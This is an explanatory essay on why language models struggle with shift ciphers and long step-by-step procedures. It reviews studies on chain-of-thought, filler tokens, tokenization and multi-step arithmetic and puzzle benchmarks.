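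| Memorised | Relies on shifts that were common in training | High at common shifts, above all 13 |
| Probabilistic | Favours answers that are likely as text | Higher for likely words at any shift |

The noisy hypothesis has two versions. If the model always counts backward, accuracy should keep falling until rot-25. If it counts in whichever direction is shorter, accuracy should be lowest at rot-13 and then rise again.

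GPT-4's results with letter-by-letter steps combined three of these patterns, and only the symbolic hypothesis clearly failed. Accuracy fell from rot-1 to rot-12 and recovered at the largest shifts, as the two-way version of noisy reasoning predicts. But it spiked at rot-13, where that version predicts the lowest point. GPT-4 also decoded likely words more accurately than unlikely ones. In rot-13, it decoded 70% of the most likely words and 26% of the least likely.

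To check these impressions, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of a correct answer when the others stay fixed. With p as the probability that GPT-4 decodes a word correctly, their model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ · output + b₂ · input + b₃ · frequency + b₄ · n + b₅ · min(n, 26 − n).

Here "output" and "input" are the log probabilities of the original word and of its enciphered form, "frequency" is how often the shift appears in C4, and n is the shift. The last term is the smallest number of places anyone has to count. Every factor except the input probability had a clear effect, with less than one chance in 10¹⁵ of so strong a result by luck.

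That figure is more convincing for output probability than for frequency and distance, which are the same for every word at a given shift. There are only 25 shifts, and one of them, rot-13, is far more common than the rest. A plain logistic regression treats the 500 words at each shift as independent evidence about that shift, which exaggerates the certainty. The effect of frequency in this experiment depends heavily on rot-13, but the failure at rot-2 in McCoy and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion without relying on rot-13.

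### How much noise can explain

Prabhakar and colleagues describe the noise in words, but a simple formula makes the prediction clearer. Suppose that moving a letter by one place succeeds with probability q, that the slips are independent, and that GPT-4 always takes the shorter way round. Decoding one letter then takes min(n, 26 − n) moves, and a seven-letter word takes seven times as many, so

P(whole word correct) = q^(7 · min(n, 26 − n)).

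If q, the chance of getting each move right, is 0.99, GPT-4 should decode 93% of words in rot-1, 75% in rot-4, 40% in rot-13 and 93% again in rot-25. Accuracy falls so low in rot-13 because decoding a word takes 91 moves, and the small chance of error on each one adds up. The formula roughly matches how GPT-4's accuracy varied across most shifts, but its accuracy peaked at rot-13, where the formula predicts the minimum.

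Some of the noise was systematic. For shifts from 20 to 23, the researchers worked out which shift GPT-4 had actually applied to each letter. The results peaked at the correct shift, n, and at 26 − n, which means GPT-4 often moved a letter the right distance in the wrong direction. In rot-22, for example, "cat" becomes "ywp". Moving each letter forward four places recovers "cat", whereas moving it back four gives "usl". Enciphering "ywp" a second time also gives "usl", so GPT-4 may instead have encoded when it should have decoded. Either way, it was misapplying a rule, since a model that was only guessing likely words wouldn't make this mistake so consistently.

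The same mistake doesn't change the answer in rot-13, because moving 13 letters forward or back leads to the same letter. Some of the spike at 13 may therefore come from this property of the cipher rather than from how often GPT-4 has seen it. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute the spike to memorisation. The standard-prompt results suggest that they are largely right, but the size of the spike may not reflect memorisation alone.

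The researchers also varied temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. If GPT-4 had put all its probability on the correct next letter, temperature would have made no difference. They report that accuracy in rot-13 fell from 30.0% at temperature 0 to 0.33% at temperature 1. The drop fits the noisy hypothesis, but its size is doubtful because the 30.0% is hard to reconcile with the 70% and 26% reported for the most and least likely words. The three groups in between would have to average 18%, below even the least likely words.

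### Right answers after wrong steps

Prabhakar and colleagues compared the letters in GPT-4's steps with its final answer. If the steps gave S, T, A and Z, a model that simply joined the letters would answer "STAZ", but one that favours likely text might answer "STAY". That change would correct the answer if the Z was a mistake, and introduce an error if "STAZ" was right. They counted how often correct and incorrect steps led to correct and incorrect answers in rot-4 and rot-13, using 100 words from the most likely group and 100 from the least likely.

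| Shift and words | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-4, likely | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Rot-4, unlikely | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Rot-13, likely | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Rot-13, unlikely | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

For likely words in rot-13, GPT-4 gave 70 correct answers, but 55 of them followed steps with at least one wrong letter. The final answers therefore made its decoding look far better than it was. For unlikely words in rot-4, the final answers made its decoding look worse than it was. GPT-4 worked out all seven letters correctly for 21 words, but then gave the wrong final answer for 14 of them. It ended up with only 8 correct answers, including one that followed faulty steps.

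The likelihood of the word made little difference to the steps. In rot-4, the steps were fully correct for 26 likely words and 21 unlikely ones, and in rot-13 for 16 of each. The large gap between likely and unlikely words therefore seems to arise mostly when GPT-4 puts the letters together. This makes sense because even a partly wrong set of letters can greatly narrow down the possible words. A person who decoded six letters of "mariner" correctly and got the seventh wrong could easily guess the word. The counts don't include how many letters were wrong, so we can't tell how often GPT-4 had to correct just one.

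Guessing a likely word can't explain how GPT-4 correctly decoded 19 unlikely strings in rot-13 after faulty steps. It did this only once in rot-4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had seen so much rot-13 in training that it could also decode the words directly, and could combine this with the steps when it wrote the answer. For rot-4, it may have had only the steps to rely on.

GPT-4's final answers were better in rot-13 than in rot-4, but its steps were slightly worse (32 fully correct out of 200, against 47). The rot-13 steps were still far better than noise alone would predict. If we choose q so that the formula matches the 47 correct sets of steps in rot-4, q is about 0.95, and the formula predicts fully correct steps for fewer than 1% of words in rot-13. The actual figure was 16%. Familiarity with rot-13 probably helped GPT-4 with the individual letters as well as with the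 final answer.

Prabhakar and colleagues write that GPT-4's overall accuracy was "generally lower" than it would have been if the model had joined up the letters in its steps, which seems to contradict this table. The table shows the reverse in three cases out of four. For likely words in rot-13, GPT-4 gave 70 correct answers, and joining up the letters would have given 16. Only the unlikely words in rot-4 fit the description, with 8 correct answers when joining up the letters would have given 21. The statement refers to a graph covering all 25 shifts, so it might hold at shifts that the table leaves out. But the version published by the Association for Computational Linguistics has the same wording as the preprint and doesn't explain the difference. The counts are more specific than the statement, and the argument about rescued answers depends on them.

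Musawi and Lu found that GPT-4o also sometimes wrote out correct steps and then gave a wrong answer. They also compared real words with random strings, using 25 texts of each kind. When GPT-4o was given an open-ended prompt and listed the letters without being told to, it got the following results.

| Text | Rot-3 | Rot-6 | Rot-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Random strings | 28% | 40% | 32% |

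Musawi and Lu attribute the gap to memorised pairs of words and their enciphered forms. That might explain the gap for rot-3, but it is less plausible for rot-9, where GPT-4o would have had far fewer examples to memorise. A preference for likely text would produce a gap at every shift. Random strings also tend to break into more tokens than familiar words, which could make them harder to decode. But this can't explain the gap in Prabhakar and colleagues' test, where every word had two tokens.

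In another condition, Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write a table pairing letters with their replacements, followed by the answer. Nearly all the tables had a valid format, and those that did were correct. But across encoding and decoding, GPT-4o got only 10% of real-word texts right in rot-6 and 2% in rot-9, about the same as when it gave the answer alone (11% and 4%). Even with a correct table, which lists the letters in alphabetical order, GPT-4o still had to look up each letter of the message and put the replacements in the right order. When the written steps follow the message, the model does this one letter at a time.

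### Hiding the letters and spoiling the example

These results suggest that the letters in the steps matter even when some are wrong. But perhaps GPT-4 only needed to write more lines before answering, since a model does more computation with every extra token. To test this, Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to go through the word as before but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. In a second version, the prompt showed the example with its letters visible, then with asterisks, and asked GPT-4 to think of the correct letter each time without writing it down.

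Accuracy with both versions was about the same as with the standard prompt, and many of the answers were words such as "encryption", "decoded" and "Javascript", which fit the topic of the prompt but not the message. Evidently, GPT-4 had to write out the letters themselves for the steps to help. Prabhakar and colleagues call this self-conditioning, meaning that the model writes text that makes it more likely to predict the correct answer afterward.

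This result rules out the idea that GPT-4 could already decode the cipher without writing out the letters and only needed to produce a few extra lines first. The table of steps and answers suggests that the letters served both as a store of intermediate results and as a cue for a likely word, but this result doesn't distinguish between these roles. It also doesn't show that language models in general can't calculate without writing out the steps, because nobody had trained GPT-4 to do so while producing asterisks. Other researchers have trained models that can use such filler.

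In the last test, Prabhakar and colleagues kept the letters but put errors in the worked example. One version replaced the decoded letters at random, so that f became w and g became a, but the example still ended with "stay". Another version described rot-13 but gave a worked example in rot-14. GPT-4 did about as well as it had with a correct example. It seems to have used the example as a layout rather than as a source of information about the cipher.

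This partly answers the earlier worry that step-by-step prompts might help by giving the model the procedure, since GPT-4 apparently did not need the worked letters for that. However, the faulty prompts still gave GPT-4 the procedure in words, by stating that each letter moves thirteen places backward. The examples also used rot-13, the shift GPT-4 was best at. A pupil who already knew rot-13 would also have ignored a faulty example, but might have been misled by one for rot-17. Repeating the test with rare shifts would have given better evidence of whether GPT-4 grasped the general rule.

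### Reasoning or a bag of heuristics

Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's performance with written steps reflects both memorisation and "a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning". Their main evidence for reasoning is that accuracy depends on how far GPT-4 has to count. It did better at rot-25 than at rot-20, although neither shift is common. If it had only memorised common cases, it should have done equally badly at both.

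Sceptics reply that a language model may be only a bag of heuristics, a large collection of narrow rules that each work in some cases. GPT-4 could have learned that b follows a and that c follows b, and could chain a few such rules before making an error. Its accuracy would then fall with distance, as it would under the noisy hypothesis. Nearby letters also appear together more often in ordinary text, because people write out all or part of the alphabet. GPT-4 may do well on rot-25 because it has seen "y, z" so often, not because rot-25 takes one step and rot-20 takes six.

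This is a good objection to the accuracy curve, which fits both accounts, but a weaker one to the correct steps for unlikely strings. GPT-4 worked out all seven letters for 21 of the 100 unlikely strings in rot-4. It can't have memorised the enciphered forms of strings like "xcbrouw", and their low probability as text would have made them hard to guess. If errors in different letters were independent, getting 21% of the strings entirely right means getting about 80% of the letters right, against 4% for random guessing. GPT-4 had therefore learned something about shifting letters that it could apply, though unreliably, to new strings at an uncommon shift.

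Whether to call that reasoning depends partly on how the word is defined. A set of small rules that can be chained together for any letter and any shift is an algorithm, even if each rule is narrow. The disagreement is mainly about how far the chaining extends, and for GPT-4 it clearly had limits. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 showed hardly any sign of a general procedure outside the three common shifts. With letter-by-letter steps it showed some, but a preference for likely words and a familiarity with rot-13 often determined the final answer. Many of the individual steps can defensibly be called "genuine reasoning", but the phrase is too generous for the 55 answers that were right despite faulty steps.

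The two accounts also imply different things about the inside of the network. If GPT-4 chains small rules, researchers should be able to find parts that move a letter by one place and other parts that combine those moves, whereas if it has a more general method, the same parts should handle every letter and shift. The accuracy scores and written steps can't show which account is right. Outside researchers can't examine GPT-4 this way because it is a closed model, but they could look for such parts in Llama 3.1, which showed similar trends and which Meta released for download.

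## Why written steps raise accuracy

GPT-4 decoded many more words when it wrote out the letters one at a time, but not when it wrote asterisks instead. This is partly due to the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models.

### A fixed amount of work per token

A transformer processes each token in a stack of layers. Each layer computes new results from the results of the layer below, for this token and the ones before it. The top layer's results determine the probabilities for the next token. A calculation that depends on the result of another has to happen in a higher layer, so the number of layers limits how many calculations the model can do in sequence before it writes a token. A longer prompt allows more calculations in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

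Each token the model writes becomes input to the first layer on the next pass. That pass can then start from a result that took all the layers of the previous pass to compute. A written step therefore stores a result and gives the model another pass through the layers.

Suppose someone repeatedly rearranges five cups in a row, and the model has to say where each cup ends up. If it writes down the order after every move, it can work out each line from the previous line and one new move. Without those written steps, it must combine all the moves within a fixed number of layers, however many moves there are.

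*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the computational power added by written steps depends on how the number of steps grows with n, the length of the input.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, with no known practical example |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do |
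| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve with a fixed number of layers. P is the class that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. A finite-state machine reads its input once and is always in one of a limited number of states, such as the 120 possible orders of five cups. Most theorists believe the cup problem lies outside TC⁰, though nobody had proved it when these papers came out.

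Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with T written steps can carry out any calculation that a circuit of T logic gates can. They also trained small transformers to work out the result of several rearrangements applied in sequence. A few layers were enough when the models wrote out steps, but without steps they needed many more layers or failed.

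These theorems show that a transformer with the right internal numbers exists, but not that training will find it. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that applies to every transformer, however it was trained. If the written steps are replaced with dots, a copy of the question or anything else unrelated to their content, accuracy can't exceed the best that a fixed number of passes could achieve. For a version of the cup problem with 60 possible orders, that limit is no better than guessing once the list is long enough.

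He and colleagues also erased the written steps of open reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing everything. Finished steps often state the answer, and a model can find it there even when the sentences are shuffled, but it may still have needed the right order to work the answer out.

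This doesn't mean that a transformer needs written steps to decode a shift cipher. Each letter can be decoded separately by subtracting the shift mod 26, and Li and colleagues use modular addition as their example of a task that transformers can do without steps. GPT-4's failures with the standard prompt therefore probably had more to do with tokenization and what it had learned in training.

### How tokens hide letters

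The number that stands for a token doesn't show how the token is spelled. To count the r's in "strawberry", a model must have learned how many r's are in each of the tokens "str", "raw" and "berry", as *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains.

Models learn spellings, but some learn them much better than others. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), LLaMA3-8B spelled 94% of single tokens correctly and Amber-6.7B only 59%. Every model tested got the first letter right more than 94% of the time, but accuracy fell for later letters.

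A model may also encode a word's spelling and fail to use it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), several small models counted letters with about the accuracy of guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models gave the same answer, usually 1, to most questions. Tokenization doesn't fully explain such errors. *CharBench* (2025) found that counting errors depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the word was split into tokens. But models do seem to perform worse when tokens hide spelling. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), small models did better both at spelling and on general tests when each token's spelling was added to their input.

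In a rot-4 cipher, for example, "mariner" becomes "qevmriv". GPT-4 splits "mariner" into "mar" and "iner", but it would split "qevmriv" differently, perhaps into "qe", "vm" and "riv".

With the standard prompt, GPT-4 must first write "mar". Before it does, it must retrieve q and e from one token and v from the next, move all three back four places in the alphabet, and find a token that spells the result. It then has one more pass to produce "iner" from the other four letters, and the individual letters never appear in the text.

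With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 first writes q, which only requires knowing how the first token is spelled. Now q is a separate token, and GPT-4 has to find the letter four places before it, which is m. It does the same with the other letters (e to a, v to r, m to i, r to n, i to e and v to r), then joins the results. Spelling the word out turns one question about an unfamiliar string into seven questions about single letters. There are about eight billion strings of seven letters, far too many to learn individually, but only 650 combinations of a letter and a shift.

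### Connecting facts that rarely appear together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, propose that written steps help in general because they connect things that a model has rarely seen together. For example, to answer "What is the climate of France's capital?", a model needs two facts. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages do both. A model that first writes "Paris" can use each page's information in turn. Similarly, very little text on the Internet contains "qevmriv" next to "mariner", the word it becomes when each letter is moved back four places, but a great deal of text contains the alphabet, which a model can use to decode the word one letter at a time.

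In the simplest case, A affects C only through B. The probability of C given A is then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A),

where the sum runs over every possible value of B. A model that has often seen A with B, and B with C, can estimate both factors on the right even if it has never seen A with C. Prystawski and colleagues proved that, for a simple chain of this kind, going through the intermediate values gives a more accurate estimate on average than answering directly.

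In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no facts, some of which influenced others. Certain pairs of facts never appeared together in training, and the models were tested on predicting one from the other. When each training sample showed a small neighbourhood of related facts, writing out intermediate facts made the predictions much more accurate. Writing them out made little difference when the samples showed nearly all the facts at once, and irrelevant intermediate facts didn't help. For pairs that had appeared together, the models could answer directly with almost no error.

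This fits the signs that GPT-4 relied on the steps less in rot-13 than in rot-4. The account may also explain why GPT-4 gave fluent but irrelevant answers, such as "To be or not to be", at rare shifts. When Prystawski and colleagues' models had no direct evidence about a pair, they tended to predict whatever was most common overall, and GPT-4 seems to have done something similar.

The artificial worlds are much simpler than language, and rarity in training is not the only obstacle. The 2024 study *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* found that models, including GPT-4o, couldn't combine two made-up facts they had learned through extra training unless they wrote out the steps. When one of the facts was real, they could sometimes combine them without written steps.

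### Dots in place of steps

If steps helped only by giving the model more passes, meaningless text might work as well. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained a small transformer to decide whether any three items in a list added up to zero. The items were short rows of digits, added without carrying. The model answered perfectly after a row of dots and failed without them. But it learned to use the dots only when its training also included worked solutions whose parts could be done at the same time. It did not learn to use them from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones.

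Filler dots give a model extra passes but don't carry results from one pass to the next, because each dot is fixed in advance. The model can therefore do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer chain in which each calculation depends on the one before. Pfau and colleagues noted that GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2 gained nothing from such filler, which matches GPT-4's failure with asterisks.

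Some newer models answer more accurately when filler text is added to the prompt, even without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems and had them answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45%. It solved 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question, and repeating the question five times had the same effect. With written reasoning it solved 90.6%, so filler produced only a small part of the gain that reasoning did. On a separate arithmetic test, filler did not help GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%, although repeating the question raised that model's score to 68%.

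The effect also depends on the task. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) found that filler dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on short systems of equations, but only from 21% to 24% on sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. They also examined the model's internal states while it processed the dots. When it got a sum right, they could usually find both atomic numbers and then the total. When it got one wrong, they found both numbers but not the total. The answer alone would not have shown that the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

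Written steps can help even when there is nothing to calculate. In *Thinking to recall*, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) asked reasoning models for single facts, such as the name of the tenth king of Nepal. The models recalled many more facts with reasoning switched on. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, replacing the reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, kept part of the gain. Replacing it with a short list of related facts from the reasoning, such as the previous nine kings, kept most of the gain. A wrong immediate answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

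### How much models can do without steps

Models have become much better at answering without written steps. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt estimated how long a skilled student would need for problems that a model solves half the time without steps. For Opus 4.5 it was about three and a half minutes, and the figure had been doubling roughly every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the students' times, so the trend is more reliable than the exact number.

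In September 2026, Subramani tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions that link several facts. In one question, the model has to work out which inventor Belgrade's airport honours, count the letters in that surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Longer versions require the model to identify Belgrade first.

| Starting point of the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
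|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm given as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani's rough estimate is that Astra could link four or five facts and Sol two or three. Each question had only 20 or 50 attempts, but the overall decline is what a limit on dependent calculations would produce. Astra reportedly sends tokens through some of its layers more than once, which may be why it can link more facts. Reusing layers raises the limit without removing it, and Subramani estimates that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Both models scored 0% on a cipher whose rule they had to infer from a single example, but this doesn't show whether they failed to find the rule or to apply it.

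### Needing paper to multiply

Someone who understands multiplication may still need paper to work out 347 × 86, because they have to remember 2,082 (347 × 6) while they work out 27,760 (347 × 80). The paper makes up for limited working memory, and needing it isn't a sign that the person doesn't understand multiplication. Similarly, a model that fails without written steps may still understand the concept. Without those steps, every transformer would fail on a long enough list of cup moves, even if it had learned the rule perfectly.

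But writing out steps also helps people who don't understand what they are doing. Given a table that pairs f with s, g with t and so on, a clerk could decode rot-13 one letter at a time without noticing that the code shifts the alphabet. A model that had memorised the same 26 pairs would also do better with a step-by-step prompt. The improvement alone therefore doesn't show whether the model had the concept. The clerk's table wouldn't work for a different shift, but a model might have memorised all 650 letter pairs for the 25 possible shifts. To rule that out, the questioner would have to invent a new alphabet.

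## Stating a procedure and carrying it out

A clerk with a letter table can decode rot-13 without being able to state the rule. Language models often have the reverse problem: they can state a rule but fail to carry it out. In the rot-10 chat described earlier, GPT-4 correctly stated that each letter moves back ten places, then got the first letter wrong. People also make mistakes with procedures they know well, so whether a wrong result shows that the model didn't understand the rule depends on the kind of mistake.

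### Comparing 9.9 with 9.11

In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) describes a mistake on a problem that takes hardly any work. Asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21. The correct difference is −0.79, so Claude's answer is exactly 1 too high, as if it had borrowed 1 from the units and never subtracted it. GPT-4o also chose 9.11 and mentioned software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Yet both models correctly explained that to compare decimals, you line up the decimal points and then compare the digits from left to right. Claude even used these two numbers as its worked example and concluded that 9.90 is greater than 9.11.

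Zhang calls this "comprehension without competence." "Comprehension" here means what a teacher would infer from a good explanation, and "competence" means getting the task right, which is closer to what Chomsky called performance.

Zhang blames the architecture for the gap and gives three reasons. First, each token starts with one internal representation, which has to serve in every context where the token appears. When Zhang had Meta's LLaMA2-7B-chat continue "9.11 is a", it predicted words such as "day" and "tragedy", whereas "9.9 is a" led to "number" and "decimal". Second, the layers that have to produce the result of a multiplication can't multiply exactly, so training stores memorised answers in them. Third, training a model to predict the next word doesn't reward it for connecting text that describes a procedure with text that applies it. Zhang expects the gap to persist at any scale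 unless designers change the architecture.

The argument about multiplication doesn't explain the example, because comparing two decimals requires no multiplication. It is also weaker than it looks for multiplication itself. Zhang's analysis covers networks that build every function from straight-line pieces, but LLaMA2, which Zhang tests, has layers that multiply two quantities together. And a model that writes out long multiplication needs to store only the products of single digits.

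Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, trained a small Llama model to multiply digits, add the carry, pick out a digit and join digits together, and then to combine these skills. For 5847 × 2, the model should write that 7 × 2 is 14, keep the 4, carry the 1, and continue until it reaches 11,694. They report that this training significantly improved the model's ability to carry out the algorithm and to generalise. The architecture stayed the same, so at least part of the gap between stating a procedure and carrying it out must come from training. Zhang also concedes that models trained only on arithmetic avoid the problem of mixed meanings, which again suggests that the training data is part of the cause.

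Zhang would say that written steps work around the limit without removing it, and explicitly leaves tools and reasoning aids out of the analysis. The claim is therefore much narrower, covering only models that answer at once. Even for those models, its most plausible part is the missing connection between describing a procedure and carrying it out. Claude applied the rule correctly when it was already in the text, but didn't use it when given only the question.

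### Ninety-five steps of arithmetic

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, removed the need to recall a procedure by putting every step in the prompt. Each problem starts with two numbers, S₁ and S₂, and each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values. In one example, S₁ is 8 and S₂ is 7:

- S₃ = S₁ + S₂ = 15
- S₄ = S₃ − S₂ = 8
- S₅ = S₄ − S₂ = 1
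- S₆ = S₄ − S₂ = 1
- S₇ = S₂ + S₅ = 8

The correct answer is 8, which OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave without showing any working. The much smaller Olmo-3-7B answered 42 when it responded straight away and 8 when it wrote out the steps.

The researchers made 55,000 problems of this kind, with 5 to 95 steps, and tested 15 models with downloadable weights, ranging from 1.5 billion to about 1.1 trillion parameters. On average, the models' first answers were correct for 63% of the 5-step problems and 20% of the 95-step problems.

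It is tempting to read these two figures as the record of a typical model that slips now and then. As with the moves in a shift cipher, accuracy after n steps would then be pⁿ, where p is the chance of getting each step right. An accuracy of 63% at 5 steps implies

p = 0.63^(1/5) ≈ 0.91,

and at that rate a model would get fewer than 0.02% of the 95-step problems right. The actual average was over a thousand times higher.

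An average over very different models can easily behave like this. Suppose that three of the fifteen models never made a mistake, and the other twelve got each step right 88% of the time. The average would be about 62% at 5 steps and 20% at 95, although on the 95-step problems three models would score 100% and the rest almost 0%. The real models weren't divided so neatly, but they differed greatly. Over the whole test, Mistral-7B got 1.5% right and gpt-oss-120b got 60%.

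Models did about 35 percentage points better on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, where the numbers could reach about 10¹⁹⁰. When every value stayed below 100, accuracy fell only from 60% on the shortest problems to 34% on the longest. Answers of any size had to match the correct answer to three decimal places. The test therefore partly measures long arithmetic, which most people would do with a calculator.

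The strongest models rarely failed on easier problems. When starting values were between 0 and 1 and steps used only recent values, DeepSeek-V3.2 got every step right in 99.3% of 2,000 addition and mixed problems and gave the correct answer in 96.8%. These problems averaged 50 steps, so it made roughly one mistake per 7,000 steps. Its average over the whole test was 57%.

Panda and colleagues also checked the written steps. They counted a step as correct if it followed from the model's own earlier values, so one early mistake didn't make all the later steps wrong. In ten models that usually showed their working, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% in 5-step problems to 28% in 95-step problems. (The ten didn't include the three largest models.)

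This looks like a loss of concentration, but a constant error rate would produce almost the same drop. The expected share is

(p + p² + … + pⁿ) / n,

and with p = 0.96 this comes to 89% for 5 steps and 25% for 95. In the long problems, the models completed about 27 steps before their first error. Like the average accuracy, this figure combines different models, so the close match doesn't prove that any of them had a constant error rate. But the drop from 89% to 28% is no evidence that they became worse at each step.

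As the problems got longer, the share of first mistakes that involved using the wrong value, swapping two values or skipping a step rose from 22.5% to 36.3%, though arithmetic errors remained the most common. Some of the arithmetic errors were just rounding errors. When the researchers allowed an error of 1% instead of 0.1%, the share of steps that Mistral's Magistral completed before its first error rose from 52% to 85%.

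Models also did worse when a step could use values from further back. Panda and colleagues report that accuracy fell by an average of 23.85 percentage points between problems that used only the latest values and problems that used values from up to seven steps back. But for the ten models that usually showed their working, accuracy fell only from 32.4% to 22.1%. The 23.85 figure may be a relative decline, which is what the paper's chart of this effect shows. Either way, the models had trouble keeping track of values, since the instructions specified exactly which ones to use.

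Among the ten models, 29% of the incorrect responses at 5 steps and 43% at 95 steps had no readable final answer, rather than a wrong one. The prompt may have contributed, because it asked for all the intermediate steps but also for nothing except the marked answer. Seven of the models also reached the correct answer on 12–20% of problems despite a mistake in an intermediate step. In the example above, an error in S₆ wouldn't change the final answer, because nothing depends on that step.

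### The Tower of Hanoi

In an earlier and more famous experiment, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) also supplied the procedure. They gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

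The models solved small puzzles but failed at around eight disks. When the researchers added the recursive procedure to the prompt, the models still failed at about the same point. The software engineer Sean Goedecke reads the results as showing that some models managed one more disk. Mirzadeh found the result revealing because "all it has to do is follow the steps", as he told the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*.

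However, a model's success rate can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles (31 moves), 28% of seven-disk puzzles (127 moves), 8% of eight-disk puzzles (255 moves) and almost no ten-disk puzzles (1,023 moves). With ten disks, the models typically made their first mistake after about 100 moves, which fits an error rate of about 1%.

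This would also explain why supplying the procedure didn't help. The Tower of Hanoi is a textbook example in programming courses, and a model that makes 100 correct moves in a row presumably already knows how the solution goes, so telling it again wouldn't prevent slips. Shojaee and colleagues answered this objection by repeating the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places, and again found no improvement. But the pseudocode they supplied for that puzzle is a search that tries every possible move and backs up when it gets stuck. Following it means exploring many dead ends, so it doesn't save the model much work.

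A constant error rate can't explain all of these results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks, but after move 100 with ten. If each move carried the same risk of error, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both puzzles. The models also wrote less reasoning once the puzzles became too hard. Randomness in choosing tokens didn't cause the errors. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks with that randomness switched off, and did slightly better with it switched on.

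Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. Listing each move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only twelve or thirteen disks. Some models evidently cut their lists short on purpose, and one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the scoring counted every attempt at them as a failure. In these puzzles, actors and their agents must cross in a boat that holds three, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is present, which is impossible with six or more pairs. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also attributed the collapse to the experiment's setup.

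The second complaint was right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles and the largest towers from their revised paper. The first complaint explains less. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit, and a model that makes an illegal move at move 100 has not reached that limit.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both complaints on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that no single reply was long, and Gemini still began to fail at about eight disks. Length limits therefore can't fully explain the failures, although restarting from a half-finished position may be harder than carrying on. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. The length of a solution is also evidently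 a poor guide to its difficulty. On river crossings that had a solution, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, but it had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

### What small error rates add up to

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) think that critics have mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning. They designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. The researchers then name words one at a time, and the model looks up each word's number and adds it to a running total.

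Nearly all the models they tested got the first total right. Without written steps, however, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of still being right after 15 words. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

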